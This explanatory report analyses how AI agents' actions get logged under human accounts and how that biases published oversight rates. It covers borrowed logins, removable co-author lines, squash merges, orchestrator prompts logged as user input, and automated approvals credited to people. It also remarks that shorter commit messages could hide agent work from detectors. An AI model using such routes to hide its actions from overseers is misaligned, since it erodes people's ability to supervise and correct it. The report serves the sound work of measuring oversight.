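# Bounding the true oversight rate of AI agents when some of their actions are logged as human

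## What an oversight rate measures and which log entries it depends on

An oversight rate measures how closely people supervise an AI agent, usually as the share of the agent's actions that a person reviewed or approved. Organisations that run agents compute it from their logs by dividing the number of agent actions with a recorded human review by the total number of agent actions. The log therefore has to show who carried out each action and who, if anyone, checked it. Logs sometimes get these facts wrong. For example, an agent may work through a person's account, so that its actions are logged under that person's name. The rate can then be wrong even if the organisation counts every entry correctly.

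AI companies have begun to publish figures of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things that the public should be able to track: the oversight of agents' actions, the share of AI research that AI performs, and the allocation of computing power.

### Agents, actions and logs

Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent takes actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts an AI system as an agent if its tools let it do things such as run code, call an outside service or message another agent. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes the usual design, in which a large language model turns the user's goal into a plan and a second layer of software carries it out with tools, memory and connected services. The user delegates both choosing the steps and carrying them out, so a supervisor has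 more to check than the final answer.

An "agent action" here means one recorded step that an AI agent actually carried out, which may be a commit (a saved set of changes to code), a single tool call, a file change or an approval. The oversight rate depends heavily on how large a step counts as one action. Passi and Singh recount a trial in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, a geography question. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to arrive at the names of two cities. For someone who checked only the answer, the oversight rate is 100% if the answer is the only logged action, but about 1% if each message is logged as an action. Two organisations' rates are therefore comparable only if both count actions in the same unit.

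An action log is the running record of these steps. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes the log kept by GitHub, a platform where many programmers store and share code. The log's key fields record the action (such as opening a pull request, a proposal to merge new code), whether the actor is an AI agent, an identifier for the agent's working session, and the user who initiated the event. None of these fields records who approved the action. The user listed is the person who set the agent to work, and that person may not have looked at the result.

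Commits also carry names. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit by the platform's own coding agent lists Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. This identifies who acted but not whether anyone approved the action, so the co-author's name isn't proof of a review.

### What counts as oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight broadly as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Most oversight takes one of four forms, and each leaves a different trace in a log.

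With approval, the agent pauses to ask permission before an action, and the log gets one entry per request. With review, a person examines the work afterwards, and the log shows this if the reviewer signs off. With interruption, a person halts or redirects an agent while it runs. The log records the halt but not the many actions that the person watched and let pass. Steering, as Passi and Singh use the word, happens before the run starts, when the user writes instructions, restricts which folders the agent can open, or sets a budget for tool calls. It can affect every later action without being recorded in the log entry for any of them.

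People also replace one form of oversight with another. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent proceed without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A rate that counts only approvals would show this as a decline in oversight. Anthropic interprets it as a change of method, from approving each step to watching for trouble, and argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. It also says experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Mitchell and colleagues are less optimistic about both methods, because people who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, and agents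 produce steps faster than an observer can follow.

A recorded review need not be an effective one. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six short programming tasks, using a coding agent whose first attempt the researchers controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a fault that the automatic checks caught in two, and contained a silent defect, a fault that the checks missed, in the other two. Participants' code had to pass these checks before they handed it over, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

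Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable outcome, participants resolved the defect in 28 and missed it in 43. Obvious carelessness does not explain the misses, because participants did some checking beyond what the study required in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 23 tasks, though, the checking was only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own solution. In 40 tasks, participants tested a risk that the task's requirements raised. Of these tests, 35 produced evidence of the defect, but in five of the 35 the participant did not understand what the evidence meant.

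Sometimes only a narrow range of tests could reveal a fault. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would have passed, while one with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, since the total should have been zero. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the fault, as they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses.

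An ordinary log would show all 71 tasks as agent work that a person had checked and accepted, for an oversight rate of 100%, although people had dealt with only 39% of the defects. The 39% figure is specific to the experiment. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and it rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. Short exercises with planted faults also differ from work on a large codebase. But the gap between how often people approved the work and how often they dealt with the defects is wide enough to matter for any oversight rate. Better logs can make the count of reviews accurate, but they cannot improve the reviews.

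### Three figures under one name

Published "oversight rates" often measure different quantities. At least three are in use, and they differ in what they count and what they divide by.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agent actions reviewed | Agent actions that a person reviewed or approved | All agent actions |
| Share of all work in which a human took part | Actions that a person carried out, plus agent actions that a person reviewed or approved | All actions, human and agent |
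| Human interventions per agent action | Occasions on which a person stopped or redirected the agent | All agent actions |

Anthropic estimates that 73% of tool calls appear to have a human in the loop, a loose measure of the share reviewed that the company regards as an upper bound. Human participation can also be measured by the share of work that agents complete alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures the effect of agents on the company's own research, puts this share at 46% for research tasks of two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Intervention counts use different denominators. Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, but the number of actions varies between sessions.

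All three figures depend on the same two log fields, who acted and who approved. The first field determines which entries go into the denominator of the share reviewed and of the intervention figure. The denominator of the participation figure is every action, so an error about who acted changes only the numerator, where an action that an agent took alone counts as human work if it is logged under a person's name. The second field, which has to be read broadly enough to cover reviewers and people who interrupt, determines whether a check was human. An automatic rule or a second agent can approve an action, and if the log credits that approval to a person, all three numerators can be too high.

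### Why the rate matters for safety decisions

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and development and how this affects human control over the process. It analyses the effect on control in terms of an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Companies need to know whether human review is keeping pace with their AI systems' output, or whether they should spend more on safety research and oversight. Governments may have to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement. Overestimating the oversight rate makes the gap look smaller than it is, which weakens the case for additional spending or a required minimum.

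Several of the proposed metrics concern oversight directly. Companies would survey researchers about how AI was involved in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or deploying a model, and how people oversaw it. Time-tracking software would show how many hours researchers spend reviewing AI output. A permission list would set out which actions AI systems may take and what level of human approval each one needs. Companies would also go back over AI-generated outputs, such as a random selection of pull requests, and record whether and how a person reviewed each one, which defects it had and when somebody found them.

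Of these metrics, the retrospective study of outputs comes closest to a plain review rate, though none is exactly that. It attaches a review record to each item and then checks whether items with more oversight have fewer defects. Chan and colleagues rank it as the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies, partly because real outputs mix human and AI-generated work. An organisation may first have to build a system that tags which portions came from AI, because it can't calculate how much of its AI output people reviewed without identifying that output.

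The approver field also has problems. Chan and colleagues note that written permissions may not match practice, and that human approval can be perfunctory. They add that outsiders would struggle to verify figures that companies collect themselves, and that a company might understate how much it has automated for fear of government intervention. A log that records agents' work under employees' names would understate automation even if no one intended it to.

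### The running example and its symbols

This example uses an invented log of 100,000 actions. For each action, the log records the actor as either an agent or a human, and records whether a person reviewed the action. The reviews in the second row are ordinary ones, in which an employee looks over what appears to be a colleague's work.

| | With human review | Without human review | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
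| Logged as the agent's | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Logged as human | 48,000 | 32,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 66,000 | 34,000 | 100,000 |

The recorded oversight rate is the share of actions logged as the agent's that have a recorded human review or approval. Its symbol is *r*, and in this log

*r* = 18,000 / 20,000 = 90%.

The share of all work in which a human took part is higher, at 98%. It counts the 80,000 actions logged as human and the 18,000 agent actions with a review, which together make up 98,000 of the 100,000 actions. An organisation could publish either number as its oversight rate, and its arithmetic would be correct. The table has no column for interventions, but the rate of interventions per agent action would have the same denominator as *r*, 20,000.

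Both percentages are calculated as if the log's labels were correct. Misattribution means recording an action under the wrong kind of actor. It can happen in either direction, but here the term refers to recording an agent's action as a human's unless stated otherwise. Such an action is called a hidden agent action. Approver misattribution is the corresponding error in the approver field, where a person is recorded as having given an approval that came from an agent or an automatic rule.

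Three further quantities describe what happened, as opposed to what the log recorded:

- The true oversight rate, *θ* (the Greek letter theta), is the share of all agent actions, hidden ones included, that a human reviewed or approved.
- The miss rate, *m*, is the share of all agent actions that the log records as human. Its complement, 1 − *m*, is the log's sensitivity: the chance that it labels an agent action as the agent's. The matching term for human actions is specificity, the chance that the log labels a human action as human.
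- The oversight rate among hidden actions, *h*, is the share of hidden agent actions that a human reviewed or approved.

The safety questions that Chan and colleagues raise call for *θ*, while the log supplies *r*. To see how the two relate in the example, suppose that the 20,000 actions in the first row really were the agent's and that people really gave the 18,000 reviews. Write *H* for the unknown number of hidden agent actions. The agent then took 20,000 + *H* actions in all, so that

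*m* = *H* / (20,000 + *H*)

and

*θ* = (18,000 + *h* × *H*) / (20,000 + *H*).

If *H* is zero, *θ* equals the recorded 90%. Otherwise *θ* also depends on *h*, and the table gives neither *H* nor *h*. The hidden actions are among the 80,000 in the second row, mixed in with human actions. That row's review rate of 60% (48,000 of 80,000) is an average over both groups, and people may well review the two at different rates.

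## How agent actions come to be logged as human, and how often

How many agent actions are logged as human depends mainly on which account the agent's software uses and what that software writes about itself. Most public evidence on how often this happens comes from software development, because public code repositories keep every commit together with its author and message. Agent actions may be mislabeled more or less often in companies' internal logs.

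### Routes from an agent to a person's name

Agent actions are most simply logged as human when a person gives the agent their password or an access token (a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password). The service then attributes everything the agent does with that login to the person. The log records a valid account name, the time and the action, but not that a program was using the account, so an auditor can't tell from the entry that an agent acted.

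The size of this error is known for one project, because agents made every commit. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of a theorem behind a result in quantum complexity theory. Of the 2,778 commits in the project's repository, only 788 (28.4%) carry a mark showing that an agent made them. The other 1,990 were logged under human accounts because early agent sessions inherited the login details stored on the machine for Git, the program that tracks versions of the code. Anyone relying on the marks would miss 71.6% of the agents' commits, even though the project openly describes its use of agents. This is only one project, and other teams may set up their machines differently.

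A coding agent can also commit under the developer's name without being given a login. Git takes a commit's author from the name and email address in the computer's settings. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that commit on a developer's behalf most often do so by running Git from the command line. Unless the agent changes the settings, Git logs the commit under the name of the person whose computer the agent ran on. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) records that replies Claude Code posts also appear under its user's account.

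Some developers let the agent edit files and then make the commit themselves. The commit is a human action, but the file edits behind it are agent actions. A log of commits misses those edits even if it correctly names the person who ran Git.

Often the only trace of the agent in a commit is a line at the end of the message that begins "Co-authored-by" and names the agent. Without that line, the commit is logged as the developer's own. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, report that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that the coding tool Cursor lets users and administrators turn its line off. In Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, the default setting for naming GitHub's Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases. A count of co-author lines could therefore rise or fall sharply even if people's use of agents stayed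 the same. Robbes and colleagues also found projects whose instruction files forbid the agent from ever signing commits.

The co-author line can also disappear after the agent has written it. When developers accept a pull request, they often "squash" it, which replaces its commits with a single new one. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that the new commit carries only the message produced at the merge, so whether the original co-author lines survive depends on how the developer or the platform composes that message. If they don't, the project's main record shows no agent, even if every original commit named one.

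Misattribution affects instructions as well as actions. Long-running agents often work under an orchestrator, a program or second agent that assigns tasks and prompts the first agent to continue. Its prompts commonly appear where a user's message would go. In the proof project described above, the software running the agents stored an objective for each session. Whenever a session would otherwise have paused for user input, the software inserted a prompt that began "Autonomous objective active. Keep working until it is verifiably done." It also passed on failed checks and review comments as follow-up messages, in the same queue as the user's messages. A log that attributes every message in the user's position to the user would record all of these as human instructions, without identifying the program that sent them, and could show dozens of them for a session that nobody was watching.

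Approval records can also fail to show whether a person made the decision. Farrag and Saber studied 121 archived items, including the documentation of four coding tools and the policies of seven providers. Cursor's documentation describes a product that checks pull requests against criteria the user has set once, then records an approval. It withholds approval in some cases, such as when an enabled security review reports findings that need a person. Otherwise, the platform stores the same kind of record whether a person or the product's classifier made the judgement. Cursor's terms of service still make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but the record doesn't show whether the user did.

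An organisation that counts all such approvals as human commits approver misattribution. It might avoid the error by checking which account submitted each approval, but only if automated approvals come from separate accounts. In the proof project, some automated reviews appeared under authors' accounts. GitHub's audit log also records only that someone submitted a review, not whether the review approved the change. Farrag and Saber's evidence comes from documentation, so it shows that vendors offer automatic approval but not how many approvals are automatic.

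### The census of 180 million repositories

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) measured how much agent activity a single detection method misses. They applied four layers of detection to three snapshots of World of Code, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. World of Code is an archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other sites.

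To check the layers, they drew random samples of commits for each combination of layer, snapshot and agent. They looked up each commit's project and full message, then marked the match by hand as correct, false or uncertain. In the table, precision is the share of matches that were correct.

| Layer | What it looks for | Precision, October 2025 | Precision, April 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bot account | An author address that belongs to the agent itself | 100% of 92 | 100% of 92 |
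| Message signature | Text in the commit message, such as a co-author line | 75.0% of 80 | 90.5% of 95 |
| Author-name suffix | A tag that the tool adds to the developer's name, such as "(aider)" | 78.9% of 38 | 86.8% of 38 |
| Configuration file | A file that sets up an agent, such as CLAUDE.md | not tested | 92.0% of 50 |

The December 2024 results were not checked by hand because the necessary data was no longer available. For configuration files, the figure shows only that the file was a genuine configuration file for that agent, since a project can contain one without anyone using the agent.

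The checking also led to changes in the search patterns. The original pattern for Replit, a service that writes and commits code automatically, matched four commits in the October 2025 snapshot, only one of them correctly. A fuller pattern found 312,705. For OpenAI's Codex, a broad search for the word "codex" picked up unrelated projects, and a stricter pattern left only 843 commits. The counts therefore depend heavily on the exact search pattern, and a working pattern can fail if an agent's standard message changes.

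Claude Code usually commits under someone else's account and leaves its name in the commit message, so a search for bot accounts misses most of its commits. In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for its bot account found 28,154 commits, and the search of commit messages found about 822,000 more. The bot account thus accounted for 3.3% of the combined total of 850,157. In the April 2026 snapshot, its share was 4.0% of 886,122.

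The 3.3% is a relative recall, meaning the bot account's share of the commits found by all the methods combined, not of all Claude Code commits. If a user switched off the co-author line, or a squash removed it, the commit is probably missing from the 850,157. Including such commits would increase the total but not the 28,154, so the bot account's share of all Claude Code commits would be lower than 3.3%.

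False matches in the message search inflate the total and so understate the bot account's share. If the search's 75% precision in that snapshot held for Claude Code, the combined total would fall to about 645,000 genuine commits and the bot account's share would rise to about 4.4%, before adding any commits the search missed. The 75% comes from a sample that mixed several agents, so it may not fit Claude Code. Either way, a log that recognised Claude Code only by its account would miss roughly 95% of its commits or more. Searching the messages too would catch far more of them, but the census can't show what proportion, because nobody knows how many commits left no trace. Capture–recapture can estimate that number from the overlap between detectors, but it needs assumptions of its own.

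Applying the 3.3% to other agents would be a mistake. GitHub's Copilot coding agent commits under its own account, and the census found 1,127,201 of its commits in the October 2025 snapshot. Codex shows up mainly in pull requests. AIDev, a separate dataset of agents' pull requests, lists 814,522 from Codex, while the census found only 843 Codex commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the gap to squashing, which removes the agent's name when the work is merged. Claude Code shows the reverse pattern, with 850,157 commits but only 5,137 pull requests. Over the period that AIDev covers, the pull requests reveal 1,915 repositories using Claude Code and the commits reveal 7,102. The miss rate of an organisation's log therefore depends on which agents its staff use, which records it keeps and how carefully it searches them.

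A project's configuration files can suggest that developers used an agent even when no commit shows it. In April 2026, 21,078 projects contained a configuration file for Claude, and 63.6% of these had at least one commit with Claude's account or message signature. Developers in the remaining 36.4% may have used Claude without leaving its name in a commit, or may have set it up and never used it.

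### Human work logged as the agent's

The hand checks also give some idea of how often the reverse error occurs, where a person's commit is logged as an agent's. Of 146 correct matches from the message search, seven (4.8%) were commits written by a person that only listed an agent as co-author. Those seven would be mislabeled in a log that attributes every commit with a co-author line like this to the agent. Searching for agents by name can also mistake people for agents, because some developers are called Claude. In two samples of eight commits whose author's name contained "Claude", the agent was responsible for none of the commits in one sample and half in the other.

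Other studies use similar searches. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories, counting any commit whose author or co-author field contained a name such as "claude", "cursor" or "copilot". This rule can also match commits by a developer named Claude and commits that a person wrote with an agent listed as co-author.

Labelling larger units also causes the reverse error, in which human actions are logged as the agent's. A pull request may contain commits by both an agent and a person, so labelling all of it as the agent's misattributes the person's commits. Horikawa and colleagues give this as a reason for classifying single commits. These errors inflate the agent's total, which distorts an oversight rate differently from agent actions logged as human.

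Labels based on an agent's own account are the most reliable. Khosravani and Mockus checked 184 of them, and all were right. A person's name on a commit is less reliable because it may mean only that nobody recorded the agent.

### What declared use can and cannot show

Several studies count traces of agents across many projects. In a January 2026 study, Robbes and colleagues catalogued the files, commit signatures, branch names and labels that agents leave on GitHub. More than 40% of the projects with some marker of agent use had no marker in their commits. This figure doesn't give the rate at which agent commits are missed, because it counts projects, which may contain one agent commit or thousands, and because some of these projects may have a configuration file but no agent activity.

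The same team's larger study, *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. By the end of May, the estimate had risen to between 31.63% and 38.23%. The researchers warn that users can disable all the traces agents leave in commits, so the method works only where users have left them on.

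Counts of single commits give much lower figures. In the GitHub repositories behind the most-depended-on software packages, 17,279 of 589,798 commits (2.93%) carried an explicit AI marker in the year to 29 July 2026. The monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. These figures count only disclosed use, so a developer who used an agent for every commit and never said so would add nothing to them. Some of the increase could also come from tools that began to add the marker by default.

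Nearly all of the growth in visible AI use in these repositories between August 2025 and July 2026 came from lines declaring AI assistance, which users can switch off. The share of these commits with such a line rose from 0.08% to 4.92%, while the share made under an agent's own account barely moved, from 0.40% to 0.41%.

### Agents among entries labelled human

Another approach is to look for agents among the entries that a dataset labels as human. *AgenTag* (2026) did this with 6,618 of the pull requests labelled human in AIDev and found that 5.0% contained explicit identifiers of an agent. The contributors had disclosed the agent themselves, so these labels were wrong or at least incomplete.

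*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports a similar figure from a smaller sample. An automated screen of 200 pull requests labelled human found explicit AI attribution in nine (4.5%) and generated content in another nine. It classed 73 as suspicious and found no sign of AI in the other 109. The 73 are unconfirmed, and some of the 109 may also have involved AI, because assistance on a developer's own computer may leave no trace in the pull request. The explicit cases are therefore best read as a minimum.

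The miss rate is the share of agent actions that are logged as human, which also differs from the share of human-labelled entries that agents produced. Suppose a log has 100 entries under agents' names and 100 under people's names, and agents produced 5% of the second group. The miss rate is then 5 out of 105, or about 5%. If the log instead has 900 entries under people's names, the same 5% is 45 entries, and the miss rate is 45 out of 145, or about 31%. When most logged work is human, even a small proportion of wrong labels can hide a large share of agent actions.

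Software that could recognise agents' work from its content would help. Horikawa and colleagues studied this using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. They removed the agents' signatures, trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others. In the main test, 5.9% of the commits were labelled as agents'. The best detector found about half of these, but only 33.2% of the commits it flagged had an agent label. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been hidden agent commits, because the researchers had to count unsigned commits as human.

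The detectors relied mostly on the length of commit messages and the size of the changes. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words, against 10 for messages labelled human. When an agent's commit was compared with a human one of similar size from the same project and month, one of the main detectors picked out Claude Code's commit about 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Asking an agent to write shorter messages might be enough to hide much of its work from this kind of detector.

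Horikawa and colleagues also describe a dispute over a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines to an open-source media player. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion, and the commits carried no agent signature. The available evidence doesn't settle who was right, but a dataset that treats unsigned work as human would record these commits as human. The researchers conclude that detectors can help people choose which commits to examine but can't replace a record made when the agent acts.

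### What organisations say about their own logs

The available evidence on companies' internal systems is an opinion survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) puts the proportion of such organisations at 68%. In the full report, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), 32% of respondents said their organisation could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The 68% figure covers all other respondents, including any who chose a weaker positive answer.

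The survey ran online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, a company that sells identity management for AI agents, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire, so it had a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. More importantly, no one compared known agent actions with what the respondents' systems had recorded. The 68% therefore can't be used to estimate the miss rate, since an organisation that is unsure about its logs may mislabel 1% of agent actions or 90%.

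The answers about accounts are more useful, because they show that the conditions for misattribution are common. Respondents could report more than one arrangement:

| How the agent is identified when it acts | Share of respondents |
|---|---:|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
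| Unsure | 12% |

For the 31%, the log would show a person's name by default. Shared accounts cause a different problem, since the log may show an account that both people and agents use. Neither percentage measures the share of actions that goes through employee logins or shared accounts. A company that ran one minor agent under an employee's login and a hundred under the agents' own identities would still count towards the 31%.

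In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or initiator, although only 25% agreed strongly. This is compatible with the 68%, because tracing an action to its initiator identifies the person who set the agent to work, and a log can contain that person's name without showing whether the person or the agent carried out the step.

### Separate identities and delegation records

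The usual proposal is to give each agent its own identity and to record separately whom it works for. With its own account or key, the agent appears in the log as the actor. A delegation record adds the person who authorised the agent and, ideally, the task and the limits of its permission. An organisation can then hold that person responsible without recording them as having done the work. This would deal with borrowed logins, shared accounts and commits under a developer's name. It would also make the co-author line less important, because identifying the agent would no longer depend on optional text.

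GitHub already does much of this with its Copilot coding agent. As described earlier, the agent is the author of its commits and the person who assigned the task is the co-author. Farrag and Saber add that the commits are digitally signed and link to the log of the session that produced them. The agent can't approve or merge its own pull requests, so a person has to do both. An auditor can therefore trace a commit to the agent's session and the person who started it, if the original commits survive the merge.

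An internet standard also distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Token Exchange (RFC 8693, published in 2020) extends OAuth, a widely used system for giving software access to an account without sharing the password. Under impersonation, the service can't tell the agent from the user, whereas under delegation the access token names the user and has a separate "actor" field for whoever is acting on the user's behalf. Actor fields can be nested, so the token can list both agents when one hands a task to another. The standard doesn't require anyone to use delegation, and it helps measure an oversight rate only if the service issues such tokens and the log keeps the actor field.

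Three systems for recording how software is built, in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore, establish that a step took place and which named identity carried it out, but not that a person reviewed the change (Farrag and Saber, September 2026 version). Identity standards can thus correct the field for who acted without correcting the approval field. To correct both, a log would also have to record whether a person, a rule or another agent made the judgement. Messages to an agent need a similar label, so that an orchestrator's prompt isn't mistaken for a user's.

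Organisations seem to want at least the first of these repairs. In the Alliance's survey, 45% of respondents chose clear separation between agent and human identities as one of the capabilities that would most help them expand their use of agents safely, and 30% chose standard ways for agents to authenticate. But better identities would apply only to new entries. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that toolmakers record attribution when the commit is made, because later detection can't recover a signature that someone has removed.

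## Which way misattribution pushes an oversight rate

If a log records some agent actions as human, its count of agent actions is too low. The oversight rate calculated from it, however, is too high only if people review the mislabeled actions less often than those logged as the agent's. The rate is too low if they review the mislabeled actions more often, and correct if they review both equally often, no matter how many actions are mislabeled.

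### The bias in the review rate

Two assumptions keep the derivation simple: the log never records a human action as the agent's, and it is right about which actions a person reviewed. A share *m* of the agent's actions is then hidden and a share 1 − *m* is visible. People reviewed a share *r* of the visible actions and a share *h* of the hidden ones, so the true rate is the weighted average

*θ* = (1 − *m*)*r* + *mh*.

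Subtracting this from *r* gives the error in the recorded rate:

*r* − *θ* = *m*(*r* − *h*).

The direction of the error depends on the sign of *r* − *h*. The miss rate *m* can't be negative, so it affects only the size of the error. If *h* equalled *r*, an organisation would publish the right rate even if its log missed 90% of its agents' actions.

In the running example, suppose 8,000 of the 80,000 actions logged as human were really the agent's, and people reviewed 2,800 of those 8,000.

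| Agent actions | Reviewed | Not reviewed | Total | Review rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Visible | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 90% |
| Hidden | 2,800 | 5,200 | 8,000 | 35% |
| All | 20,800 | 7,200 | 28,000 | 74.3% |

The miss rate is 8,000 / 28,000, or 28.6%, and the gap between *r* and *h* is 55 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives an error of 15.7 points, the difference between the recorded 90% and the true 74.3%.

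If people had reviewed 7,200 of the hidden actions, *h* would have been 90% and the recorded rate would have been correct. If they had reviewed all 8,000, the true rate would have been 92.9% and the recorded rate 2.9 points too low. When the recorded rate is this high, hidden actions can put the true rate much further below it than above it.

The same table shows that 2,800 of the 20,800 reviewed agent actions (13.5%) were logged as human, compared with 5,200 of the 7,200 unreviewed ones (72.2%). This is differential misattribution, which means the error is more frequent in one group than in the other. The term comes from epidemiology. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls an error non-differential if, for example, sick and healthy people are equally likely to have their exposure misrecorded.

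Simulations of vaccine studies show the same pattern. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* compares the estimated effect of a vaccine with the true effect as a ratio, where 1 means no bias. When the disease test gave no false positives and missed cases equally often in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the median ratio stayed between 1.01 and 1.03. When the test found 97.5% of cases among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the ratio was 1.09. Swapping the two percentages reversed the direction of the bias, giving a ratio of 0.96.

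### Why people may review hidden actions less

Many controls depend on which account is used. GitHub's Copilot agent, for instance, can't merge its own pull requests, but an agent using a developer's login can do whatever that developer can. If developers can merge their own work without approval, the agent can too.

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this freedom can matter. The study compared 1,059 agent pull requests with 953 human ones, all opened in the same five projects in the first half of 2025. Almost all the agent ones came from Devin, a coding agent that works through its own account. Among pull requests that nobody other than the author had approved, the projects merged 61% of the human ones but only 12% of the agent ones. In 88% of those human merges, the author merged the pull request.

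In airbyte, one of the five projects, someone other than the author approved 72 of 169 agent pull requests (43%) but only 17 of 162 human ones (10%). If nobody suspected an agent, a hidden agent's pull request would be treated like other work submitted under a person's name, so the 10% can stand in for *h*. It isn't a measurement of *h*, because Qi and colleagues removed from the human group the AI-written pull requests they could identify. With *r* at 43%, *h* at 10% and the running example's miss rate, the recorded rate would be about 9 points too high.

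The type of account seems to matter elsewhere too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found visible human feedback or edits in 54 of 156 merged pull requests from its Copilot and Devin samples, but in only 2 of 200 from Codex and Cursor, whose users typically submit the work themselves.

Combining teams can also make *h* lower than *r*, even if each team reviews hidden and visible actions at the same rate. Suppose two teams' agents each take 1,000 actions. An established team reviews 90% of them, and 10% are hidden in its log. A new team reviews 50%, and 60% are hidden. Each team's recorded rate is correct, but the combined log has 1,300 visible actions, of which people reviewed 1,010, for a recorded rate of 77.7%. The true rate is 70%. The recorded rate is too high because the new team, which reviews less, contributes fewer visible actions. This may well happen in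 practice, since *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) argues that undetected agent activity is much more common in newer projects, though it doesn't establish whether those projects also review less.

### Why people may review them more

When an agent works in a developer's own editor, the log often names only the developer. The developer may have watched every step, but the log doesn't show whether they did. Robbes and colleagues note that a developer's involvement in an agent's commit can range from giving the agent broad permissions and trusting the result to reading the code closely and rewriting much of it.

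Project rules can also raise *h*. If a project requires a second person to approve every change, an agent's work gets that review no matter whose name is on it. Some projects give more attention to work under a person's name. In crewAI, another of the five projects that Qi and colleagues studied, someone other than the author approved 205 of 284 human pull requests (72%) but only 31 of 283 agent ones (11%). If hidden agent pull requests there were approved as often as the human ones, a log with the running example's miss rate would understate the oversight rate by about 17 points.

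The name on a pull request may affect whether it gets merged, as one case illustrates. Devin proposed deleting two lines of crewAI's code that, according to its description, duplicated results in the prompt. An automated review appeared two minutes later, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The delay may have had causes other than the name.

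The direction can also change over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of merged agent pull requests in a sample of public GitHub projects had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the level for human pull requests, about 14%. If hidden agent work had been reviewed like human work throughout, the recorded oversight rate would have been far too low at first and roughly right by the end.

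*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that in January 2025 reviewers approved agent pull requests 7.1 percentage points less often than human ones from the same projects, but by June they approved them 10 points more often. These figures describe how reviewers decided, not what share of pull requests got a review. They matter for an oversight rate that counts only approvals.

### The answer can depend on what counts as oversight

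Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared 9,616 agent pull requests with 5,574 human ones from the same projects. Their counts give three different answers about which group gets more oversight:

| What counts as oversight | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any recorded review, including automated ones | 71.1% | 65.5% |
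| Any recorded participation by a person | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| A review in which only people took part | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Suppose again that hidden agent pull requests are treated like human ones. The recorded rate would then be too high on the first measure, almost right on the second and too low on the third. Only the second and third concern human oversight, but an organisation that can't tell automated reviewers from people may publish something like the first.

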